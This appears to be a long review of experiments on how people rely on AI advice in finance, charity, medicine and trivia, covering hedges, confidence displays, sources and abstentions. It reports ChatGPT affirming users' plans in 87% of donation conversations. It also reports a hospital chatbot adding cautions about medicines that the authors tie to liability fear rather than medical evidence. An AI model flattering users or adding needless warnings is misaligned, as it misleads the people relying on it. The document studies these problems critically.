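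That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The published averages imply that the personalised adviser misunderstood only about seven of the 29 people. With so few people ranking only four stocks each, random rankings could easily produce an average of −0.23. The researchers also didn't decide at random whom the adviser would misunderstand. Some participants gave it wrong information because, for example, they confused growth stocks with value stocks, and that confusion could have made them rank the stocks badly whatever it told them.

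In other cases the adviser made the mistake, recording preferences the participant hadn't expressed. This was more likely when people were unsure or contradicted themselves. A human expert who did the same interviews captured 85% of the preferences on average, compared with 70% for the AI advisers. The gap was widest for the investor who liked risk and undervalued companies, where the expert captured 89% and the AI advisers 53%.

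### Whether clients noticed

After each set of conversations, participants rated the adviser in seven ways on a seven-point scale. The basic adviser averaged 5.76 for understanding participants' needs, and the personalised one averaged 5.72. Both scored 5.69 for trust in their competence. The personalised adviser scored significantly higher only for providing the financial knowledge people needed, and one significant result among seven ratings could be due to chance.

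With 29 participants, the study could have missed a small difference. But the ratings for understanding are surprising because the basic adviser had no information about the client's needs when it discussed the stocks. One possible reason is that both advisers had interviewed the participants, who couldn't see that the software had withheld their answers from the basic adviser. If so, follow-up questions can make a chatbot seem to understand someone whether or not it uses the answers. That is a risk with the remedy Bean recommends for medical chatbots.

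The personality comparison fits the research on confident human advisers. Takayanagi and colleagues told one adviser to be extroverted, agreeable and open, and the other to be conscientious and more anxious. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain words. Reading the conversations, the researchers found that the extroverted adviser tended to dwell on a stock's attractions and overlook serious drawbacks. Seven of the 31 participants called the extroverted adviser clear, assertive and cheerful, and thought the other analytical but less confident.

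Participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser to help them choose stocks (5.46 against 4.88), a difference that remained significant after correcting for the seven ratings tested. Participants whom both advisers had understood also reported more emotional trust in the extroverted one (5.24 against 4.71). The two advisers scored about the same on most of the other ratings.

The evidence that the extroverted adviser led to worse choices is weaker. The average correlation was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one, and the researchers report no significance test for the difference. If people ranked four stocks at random, two groups of this size would often differ by that much. A safer conclusion is that people preferred the more positive, extroverted adviser even though it helped them no more than the conscientious one, and possibly less.

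### High trust and unchanged donations

A charity experiment with a much newer model found that people can trust an adviser without changing their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winners' decisions with real money. Some people discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some talked to another participant, and others decided alone. The researchers analysed data from 572 people, including the human advisers.

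People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.64 against 4.35 out of 7) and its advice as more convincing and of higher quality. Yet average donations did not differ significantly. People chose to donate £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

The human advisers set a low standard for comparison, since they were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of charity and wrote about 65 words per conversation, while ChatGPT wrote 525. Everyone was told whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot, but only 64% of those paired with a person believed it. The main results were the same when the analysis included only people who believed what they were told.

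The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect on donations. The published statistics are compatible with ChatGPT having lowered the average by as much as £10 or raised it by about £1. Increases and decreases could also have cancelled out in the average, but most people with an adviser didn't move far from the amount they had said they preferred before the conversation. These first amounts account for about two thirds of the variation in their final decisions.

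ChatGPT affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model accommodated users' views.

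Reliance can be measured only when the adviser and the person disagree. ChatGPT mostly agreed with people, so this experiment provides little evidence of whether they would follow a chatbot that disagreed with them. Participants noticed the agreement, rating ChatGPT's advice as closer to their first opinion and more reassuring than the human advice, but still trusted ChatGPT's advice more. With both kinds of adviser, people who saw more agreement were less likely to think the adviser was trying to manipulate them.

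There is no correct amount to give to charity, so the study can't show whether people's trust was justified. In medicine and finance, agreeing with a user's first opinion could do more harm, because that opinion can be wrong.

### Patients who used a chatbot before seeing a doctor

The best evidence from real decisions comes from a hospital in China's Sichuan province. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked there with a company that had adapted a general-purpose language model for health questions. For a month in the summer of 2025, patients who booked online with certain doctors had an even chance of receiving a link to the chatbot. The patients had their own symptoms and went on to see a doctor, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of made-up scenarios.

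Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which the hospital offered it, and they usually sent one message and got one reply. Even so, offering it changed what happened at the hospital. The table compares patients with and without access to the chatbot across 11,666 completed visits to the same doctors.

| Outcome | Average across all visits | Effect of offering the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
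| Doctor prescribed any medicine | 87% | −4.6 percentage points |
| Doctor ordered any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 percentage points |

These effects average over everyone with access, including the 83% who didn't use it. Dividing by the share who did gives an estimated fall of 27 percentage points in prescriptions and a rise of 16 points in tests among users. This assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it. A fall of 27 points is very large for one short exchange, so the average effect across everyone with access is the safer figure.

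The changes matched the chatbot's advice. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time. When it mentioned antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, it usually warned about side effects or self-medication, and it recommended them without caution only 7.8% and 3.8% of the time, respectively. It also raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned general medicines in 11.4% of exchanges, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.9%.

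This may help explain why the hospital chatbot changed decisions when ChatGPT didn't change donations. Patients asking what was wrong with them had a less settled opinion for the chatbot to agree with, and it introduced options they hadn't mentioned. The effects were larger among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere, which suggests patients brought the advice into the consultation. In a survey, about 81% of those who had used the chatbot said they had told their doctor.

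Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of liability, since recommending a drug could expose a company to legal claims, while patients and hospitals bear the cost of an unnecessary test. They sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When these models mentioned a test, each recommended it without caution at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' caution reflects design choices rather than medical evidence.

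Some extra caution about drugs is reasonable, because they usually carry more direct risks than tests do. Part of the variation also comes from how the researchers classified replies. For instance, they counted "the doctor may prescribe" as a clean recommendation, which raised GPT-4o's figure. But a warning that appears on nearly every mention of antibiotics can't help patients tell when antibiotics are a bad idea, though patients seem to have responded to the warnings anyway.

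The experiment doesn't show whether they were right to. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics and traditional medicines, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but nobody checked which ones. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a result of borderline statistical significance. They may have been healthier or only felt less need to come back.

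### What patients said and what they did

Of the chatbot users who answered a survey, 84% called it very helpful and 11% somewhat helpful. But patients with access to the chatbot were less happy with their doctors, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of other patients. They also described communication as less smooth, although their doctors tended to say that these patients explained symptoms more clearly. The chatbot's interface had prominently displayed a reminder that it didn't replace professional advice and that users should follow their doctors' recommendations.

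The hospital's records don't show the same loss of confidence in doctors. Patients with access to the chatbot bought prescribed medicines and completed ordered tests about as often as other patients did. The survey may be misleading, because only 13% of patients answered it and those with access were less likely to respond. Patients with access may also have doubted their doctors' advice more but followed it anyway, in which case the records would not show the change.

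### Newer models and legal advice

Of these four experiments, only the charity study used a model released in 2026, and its question had no right answer. The others used older or smaller models, so their error rates probably don't apply to the best current chatbots. Users may still struggle to supply the right facts and choose between suggestions even with a more accurate model, because these tasks depend partly on the user.

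None of the four experiments covers law, where it may be especially easy to leave out a relevant fact. In the pet dispute that Schneiders and colleagues used, a tenant who thought only the written lease counted might never mention the landlord's spoken permission. The chatbot's answer could then be correct for the facts the tenant gave but wrong for the tenant's actual situation. People already use chatbots for serious legal matters. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Shah and Levy, which found that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people who represent themselves in American federal civil courts.

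## Experiments that add hedges, confidence scores or sources to AI answers

A chatbot's answer might be easier to judge if it began with a hedge, showed a confidence score or linked to its sources. To test this, researchers give different groups different versions of the same answer and compare what people decide. Most of these experiments keep the facts and reasoning the same in every version, but in the one by Steyvers and colleagues, the reasons changed along with the tone.

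### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory. The AI answers came from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's AI search engine, and were right for four questions and wrong for four. Participants could search the web and open the links in the answers.

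The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw answers that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group had no AI answers. Right and wrong answers alike were hedged, so people couldn't use the hedges to tell which answers were wrong.

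| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
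| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") made people agree with the AI less often, lowered their confidence in its answers and raised their own accuracy by about 9 percentage points. All three effects were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear") had smaller effects in the same direction, none of them significant. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference was in how willing people were to use the system, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better.

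People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the AI, but they rated its competence and honesty about as highly as the other groups did. One participant called its answers "very non-committal". A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot may therefore have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they helped participants the most.

The hedges had no significant effect on the average time per question. Within the impersonal group, though, people spent 2.23 minutes on hedged answers and 1.84 on unhedged ones.

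### Why randomly placed hedges helped

In a further, unplanned analysis, Kim and colleagues separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often people's own final answers were correct.

| Questions | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| AI wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

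Nearly all of the improvement came from questions the AI got wrong. The hedges didn't indicate which questions those were, so people must have found out some other way, most likely by looking up the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Even a badly calibrated hedge can help by prompting readers to check, as long as they are able to and the truth is easy enough to find.

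People in the first-person group did better whether or not the AI's answer was hedged. They were correct on 75.7% of questions with a hedge and 73.6% of those without one, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. Seeing a few hedges may have made people more careful with every answer, or this group may have happened to contain better searchers.

The group without AI did best and took less time. It did best partly because the AI was right only half the time, far less often than a current chatbot would be. Based on the rates in the table, a rough estimate is that an AI would have to be right about 75% of the time without hedges, or about 58% with first-person hedges, before people did better with it than by searching alone. This assumes that people would treat a better system's right and wrong answers as they treated this one's.

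Later papers describe this experiment inconsistently. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) states that hedging reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. In the experiment, however, first-person hedges did improve accuracy. Tao and colleagues cite the experiment, along with another, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy. But the experiment's hedges were unreliable by design, and the first-person ones made people less willing to use the system.

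### What a hedge costs when the answer is right

When users can't look things up, it matters a great deal which answers a chatbot hedges. Suppose it gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and users accept 90% of them but can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. They accept 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If the chatbot hedges every answer and acceptance falls to 70%, users accept only 14 wrong answers, but they also accept only 56 right ones.

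Suppose instead that the chatbot hedges 25 answers, 15 wrong and 10 right, and that users accept half of the hedged answers and 90% of the rest.

| Hedging | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| On all 100 answers | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| On 15 wrong and 10 right answers | 68 | 12 | 85% |

Hedging everything makes users more cautious but no better at choosing. The targeted hedges prevent more errors and lose only four right answers instead of 16. If a hedge lowers the chance of acceptance by $d$, and the chatbot hedges $h_w$ wrong answers and $h_r$ right ones, then

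$$\text{errors avoided} = d\,h_w, \qquad \text{right answers lost} = d\,h_r$$

Suppose accepting a wrong answer does $L$ times as much harm as accepting a right answer does good. The hedges are then worth having when

$$L > \frac{h_r}{h_w}$$

The targeted hedges are worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 10/15, or about 0.67, times as much harm as a right answer does good. For hedging every answer, the threshold is 80/20, or 4. A wrong drug dose may well do more than four times as much harm as a right one does good, so even hedging every answer can be justified in medicine. At the hedging rates that Sadi and colleagues measured, an AI would hedge about five of the 20 errors and nine of the 80 right answers, and users would avoid only two errors.

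In the example, every right answer that the user doesn't accept counts as lost, but a user who checks a hedged answer and finds it was right has lost only some time.

### Hedges on the right and the wrong moves

Poelitz and colleagues tested well-placed and badly placed hedges with a puzzle. A person sees a target pattern and describes the pieces it needs, and an AI model with 24 similar-looking pieces places one to match each description. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who judged whether the AI had placed the intended piece and said whether they would accept the move. The AI was right only 36% of the time in these recordings.

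| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Same description, with hedges only on errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Same description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

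With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Hedges placed only on errors helped them about as much as seeing the board. The researchers had to use the correct answers to place these hedges, so no real system could do the same. The researchers hedged about half of the errors, and people still accepted 34% of the hedged moves.

For the version based on the model's own uncertainty, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its estimates were widely spread. They hedged 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of those 13 right moves fell from 87% to 49%. People distinguished right moves from wrong ones no better than with the description alone, and possibly worse.

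The model's hedges were close to random in this experiment. Hedged moves were wrong 69% of the time, compared with 64% of all moves. The model's confidence had an AUC of 0.65 across the full set of recordings, but 0.50, which is chance level, on the moves the researchers used here. More informative hedges would presumably have helped more.

Randomly placed hedges helped people with medical questions but not with the puzzle, probably because people could search the web for medical facts. People judging the puzzle could say they would ask the AI to explain, but they were watching a recording and got no reply.

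The description expressed no doubt, but it reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely affected acceptance of right ones. People knew which piece the instructions called for, and the description let them compare it with the piece the AI had chosen. A medical chatbot could do something similar by stating what it has assumed about the user. A user with an aspirin allergy who reads "assuming you are not allergic to aspirin" can correct the mistake even if she knows nothing about doses.

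### How much doubt to express

Xu, Song and Lee ran an experiment with 156 people based on Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a board a clue refers to. An AI helper expressed low, medium or high uncertainty about its suggestions. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest when it expressed medium uncertainty, whether or not the helper was accurate.

In the medical experiment, by contrast, "I'm not sure" made people less willing to use the system. People may be more tolerant of doubt in Codenames for the same reason they accept it in sports forecasts. A clue is usually ambiguous, and a player who hears "it could be" learns something about the clue as well as about the helper. The strength of the hedge may also matter, because "I'm not sure" is a fairly strong one and the strongest hedges didn't do best even in Codenames.

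Moderate hedging increased trust in an inaccurate helper just as it did in an accurate one, which is a reason for caution. Xu and colleagues advise developers to put accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

### Where in the answer to show doubt

A long answer can be mostly right but wrong in one place. If only the dose in a reply about aspirin is doubtful, a hedge on the whole reply may make the reader also doubt the advice to take aspirin. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether people do better when they can see which parts of an answer are uncertain.

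The 192 American participants had university degrees but no medical jobs. Each answered eight hard medical questions with the help of GPT-4o mini, which got four right. One group saw answers with no indication of uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw some words shaded red, with darker shading for words the model had given a lower probability as it wrote. Everyone could open links or use a search panel beside the answer.

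None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was 65.7% without an uncertainty display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. But shaded words, the display that gave the most detail about the model's uncertainty, raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was about the same for right answers (82.7% to 88.6%) as for wrong ones (51.7% to 57.3%).

One possible reason is that an answer with only a few red words looks mostly reliable. In addition, the shading measures uncertainty about word choice, which is slightly different from uncertainty about facts. A model that is equally likely to write "lowers" or "reduces" will give each word a modest probability, even if it would state the same effect of aspirin every time.

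The diagram reduced checking. People opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They checked less even though they were also less confident in their final answers (3.96 against 4.25 out of 5). One participant explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The same model had written and scored the arguments for and against a claim, but such arguments can look like the result of checking.

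With the single score, agreement and checking stayed about the same, though people became slightly less confident in their own answers. None of the displays changed people's confidence in the AI's answers.

The displays differed in format (a bar, a diagram and coloured words) and in how their scores were produced, as well as in how finely they divided the answer, so the differences in behaviour may not come from the level of detail alone. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select the scores for quality, because they wanted to reflect current methods, which often give wrong answers high confidence. Their experiment therefore shows little about what accurate scores would do. With 48 people in each group, it could also have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

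### Explanations and sources

Of these additions, sources come closest to a test of grounding, because readers can use them to check whether an answer has support, whereas a hedge is only a reason to doubt it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared sources with explanations in an experiment with 308 American adults, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*.

The questions came from books of surprising facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had ChatGPT argue for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. They then made four versions of each response: the answer alone, the answer with an explanation, the answer with three links, and the answer with both. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity, and all led to real, relevant pages. Each participant saw eight questions,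 and half of the AI's answers were wrong.

| Version | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed bare answers more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in an earlier trial got wrong. The wrong answer to such a question tends to sound more plausible than the right one.

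Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, people's rating of how well the AI had justified its answer rose from 2.6 to 5.5 for right answers and from 2.8 to 5.5 for wrong ones. Of the additions the researchers controlled, only sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

People answered most accurately with sources alone when the AI was wrong, and with both sources and an explanation when it was right. By a rough calculation from the table, adding the explanation to the sources would increase correct answers overall if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. A current chatbot would usually exceed that accuracy on questions like these, but the explanation would still lead people to accept more of its errors.

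### Whether people open the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. Participants opened at least one source for about 26% of the answers that included them. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no sources. This may be partly because careful people are more likely to open sources.

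When the AI gave a wrong answer, 63% of people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer too. Finding the right page doesn't always settle the question. To check the claim about Brazil, a reader has to find two population figures, possibly on different pages, and work out the ratio. A patient who opens a clinical guideline has a harder task, because she must also decide whether the recommendation covers someone with her history.

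How often people check sources depends heavily on the setting. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources 64% of the time. They may have been more diligent than they would be at home because they knew a researcher was listening. The experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues put a search panel next to every answer, and people who saw no uncertainty display opened links for more than half of the questions.

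Readers can also find errors by checking whether an answer contradicts itself. Three of the twelve wrong explanations did. The one about Brazil said that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Readers agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time and with the other wrong ones 83.3% of the time. Some people evidently noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted an answer that simple arithmetic would have ruled out. With only three such explanations, differences between the questions may also account for part of the gap.

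### Hedges next to citations that don't match

Real citations are often worse than the ones in that experiment, and many don't support the claims beside them. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tested whether a hedge would lead people to notice a bad citation. Six people answered trivia questions with help from a version of ChatGPT. Half of the answers contained "I'm not sure", and half cited an unrelated page. Participants could click a button to open the cited source but couldn't search elsewhere.

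Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of unhedged ones. After opening it, they adopted 58% of answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. If these figures held up in a larger study, hedges and citations would work well together, because a hedge would prompt people to check the cited source.

The study had only six participants, too few to establish its central claim that hedges reduced adoption more when the citation didn't match (by 10 percentage points) than when it did (by 6.7 points). Each percentage comes from 60 answers, so the reductions amount to six answers and four.

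The published rates are also hard to reconcile. They imply that when people hadn't opened the citation, they adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation but only about 62% of answers with a matching one. People should have had no way to tell the two apart without opening the source.

The researchers also made half of the AI's answers wrong, and adopting an answer with a matching citation was sometimes the wrong choice. But the study is one of the few to separate whether a source supports an answer from whether the answer is correct, and a larger version could measure how well people judge whether answers are grounded.

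### Marking doubtful content or removing it

All of these additions leave possible errors in the answer and rely on the reader to deal with them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested removing the errors instead. They asked 148 employees of their own company to imagine being journalists and to read ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people. On average, 43% of the facts in a biography were wrong. Participants then used the text and a link to Wikipedia to judge whether a particular statement about the person was correct.

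Different groups saw the biographies in different forms. In the aspirin reply with the wrong dose, highlighting would colour "325 mg" orange, removal would replace it with "[..]", and blurring would change it to something vaguer, such as "a daily tablet". Another version highlighted the correct facts in blue.

| Version | Trust in the AI (1–5) | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.22 | 78% |
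| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% |
| Correct facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% |
| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 86% |
| Wrong facts blurred | 3.87 | 90% |

Removing or blurring the errors produced more trust than the other versions did, and significantly better judgements than highlighting them. Readers didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete or coherent. Highlighting the errors scored lower on average than leaving them unmarked, though Do and Geyer don't report that difference as significant. People who saw the orange highlights opened the Wikipedia link least often (37%, against 56% to 60% in the other groups), but this difference could also be due to chance.

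The comparison favours removal because human annotators had already identified which facts were wrong. Removing the errors made the biographies more accurate, and people rightly trusted them more. Highlighting used the same labels and should have been almost as useful, since every orange phrase contained an error, yet people still judged many statements wrongly. They may not have known how reliable the highlights were.

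An automatic checker would miss some errors and remove some correct facts. Readers could then trust the remaining errors more, because the text would look as if it had already been checked. They would also lose information they might have been able to verify. The marker "[..]" at least shows that something is missing, so the pregnant woman could ask her obstetrician for the dose. If the reply said only "a daily tablet", she might not realise that the system had left out a dose it rated as uncertain, and could take whichever tablet she had at home.

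## Whether users prefer expressed uncertainty: satisfaction ratings and surveys

Abstaining is the most extreme way for a chatbot to express uncertainty, because the user gets no advice at all, whereas a chatbot that removes only a doubtful dose still gives the rest of its advice. Abstention spares users false answers, but a company may hesitate to offer it if customers dislike it. To find out what users want, researchers have asked them to rate individual answers and surveyed them about their views.

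### Satisfaction with true answers, false answers and abstentions

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 Americans 18 answers each and asked how satisfied they were with each one. They took 36 general questions from a public test, on subjects including health, law and money. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a true and a false answer to each question, both two sentences long. One question was whether American lawyers can lie for a client. The true answer was that they can't, and the false one was that they can exaggerate details if it helps the case.

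The researchers divided people into five groups. One group saw nine true and nine false answers. For the other four, two or four abstentions replaced equal numbers of true and false answers. Each abstention was the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question." Two of these four groups also saw a reason, either that the AI hadn't found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

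The table gives average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the average across all 18 answers, and three of its five figures were calculated from the other columns.

| Group | True answers | False answers | Abstentions | All 18 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two, no reason given | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
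| Four, no reason given | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

People rated false answers as less accurate than true ones (about 3.1 against 3.9 out of 5), but they were much more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions. Giving a reason for abstaining raised satisfaction with abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two abstentions, but when there were four, the increase was small and not statistically significant. Even the best-received abstentions scored a full point below false answers.

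These results don't show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. An accuracy rating of 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so many participants probably thought the false answers might be right. Nobody told them which answers were false until the experiment was over. The wording of the question also put abstentions at a disadvantage, because it asked how satisfied participants were with "the AI's answer" and an abstention doesn't give one.

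Participants also didn't have to act on the answers, though some of the questions would be urgent in real life, such as what to do when someone has a seizure. The ratings show how people react to an abstention before they learn how a false answer would have harmed them.

### How satisfaction ratings can reward guessing

Such first reactions matter for preference training, where raters already tend to mark down expressed uncertainty. One can put the satisfaction ratings on the scale that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, where a right answer earns one point and an abstention none. For the group that saw two abstentions with reasons, a false answer earns

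$$\frac{S_{\text{false}} - S_{\text{abstain}}}{S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{abstain}}} = \frac{2.99 - 1.91}{3.77 - 1.91} \approx 0.58$$

where each $S$ is the average satisfaction with that kind of response. In the other three groups with abstentions, the figure is about 0.7. So instead of a penalty, a false answer gets more than half the credit of a true one. A model that learned only from these ratings would do best by answering every question, even when it was certain to be wrong.

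By the ratings above, average satisfaction would fall even if a chatbot abstained only on questions it would have answered wrongly. Suppose a chatbot that would have given nine true and nine false answers abstains on two of the false ones and explains why. Average satisfaction would fall from 3.38 to about 3.26.

Real training is more complicated, because raters often compare two replies to the same question, and developers can check facts separately or reward abstention directly. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction can't stand in for accuracy when people evaluate a model. They also found that participants were more satisfied with an answer when they thought the AI was surer of it, even when the answer was false (the correlation averaged 0.51). This analysis was exploratory, and participants may have assumed that the AI was surer of answers they found convincing.

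### Rating the whole system

After the 18 answers, participants rated the system on 13 items, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it was and whether they intended to use it. People disliked individual abstentions, but abstentions didn't significantly change their ratings of the system. The system that never abstained scored only 0.09 points higher than the average of the others, with a margin of error from 0.10 lower to 0.28 higher. Nahar and colleagues cite a similar result from Papenmeier and colleagues (2023), whose participants thought a system that withheld predictions in uncertain cases was as competent and trustworthy as one that always made them.

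In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the AI. The amount of expressed uncertainty may explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues hedged half of the answers, while Nahar and colleagues replaced at most four in 18 with abstentions. Also, only one of the 13 points in the average measured willingness to use the system, so the average could hide a fall in willingness.

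Participants also thought the abstaining systems' answers were no more accurate than those of the system that always answered. They were right, because the researchers had spread the abstentions evenly over the questions, and half of the remaining answers were false in every group. If a chatbot abstained mainly when it would have been wrong, the answers it did give would be more accurate, and users might notice over time. The experiment can't show whether they would value such a system more.

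Ratings also varied with people's need for cognitive closure, which is the desire for a definite answer and discomfort with ambiguity. Participants had answered six questions about this before the experiment, including one with the statement "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People with a high need for closure rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points higher than the others. People with a low need rated it 0.24 points lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

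People with a high need for closure were also somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need. A chatbot that gave firm answers to users who liked them would therefore give more guesses to the people who are worse at recognising them.

### What the same people said about abstention

At the end, participants said how much they agreed with nine general statements about AI systems that refuse to answer. The table paraphrases five of them.

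| Statement | Average agreement (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Refusing is more ethical than risking false information | 4.12 |
| It is reassuring when an AI admits its limits instead of guessing | 3.72 |
| It is frustrating when an AI refuses to answer | 3.35 |
| Some answer is better than none | 3.03 |
| Refusing is a sign of integrity | 3.03 |

It's unclear how to read the first figure, 4.12, because Nahar and colleagues label the first, second and last statements as reverse-coded but don't say whether they calculated the averages before or after reversing the scores. If they did so after, 4.12 would mean that people strongly disagreed that refusing was more ethical. That seems unlikely, since most people would find the statement hard to reject.

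The figures suggest that people approved of abstention in principle but were dissatisfied with it in practice. These attitudes are compatible, since a person can think a pharmacist is right not to guess at a dose and still leave the shop annoyed. The statement about ethics also explicitly mentions false information, whereas participants who rated an abstention saw only that the question had gone unanswered.

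Participants were divided on whether some answer is better than none. The average was almost exactly in the middle of the scale, and responses varied widely. Giving reasons for the abstentions also made participants' views of refusals slightly less negative, by about a third of a point, whether they had seen two abstentions or four.

### Why some people wanted a prescription

Other research suggests that users judge advice by whether it gives them something to do. In July 2024, Raghunath, Thies and Jain asked adults on a large campus in Bangalore, India, to compare medical chatbots (*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, 2026). Participants ranged from researchers and engineers to drivers and kitchen staff. Working with local doctors, the team scripted the chatbots' conversations and presented them as WhatsApp screenshots.

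The first 100 participants compared two chatbots on three common complaints. Both chatbots asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One recommended the treatment in clinical guidelines, while the other recommended a treatment that Indian patients often receive but that the guidelines advise against.

| Complaint | Guideline treatment | Common local treatment |
|---|---|---|
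| Adult with a cold | Rest, fluids, steam, and paracetamol if the fever rises | Antibiotics for five days, with rest, fluids and steam |
| Toddler with viral diarrhoea | Rehydration solution and zinc | Rehydration solution and an antidiarrhoeal drug |
| Young woman with tension headaches | Painkillers by mouth if the pain is severe | An injection of paracetamol |

For each complaint, participants said which chatbot's advice they would accept. Overall, 54% chose the local treatment at least two out of three times, which isn't significantly different from an even split. Preferences differed much more clearly by education, with 72% of people who had not gone beyond grade 12 preferring the chatbot with the local treatments, compared with 36% of those with a university degree.

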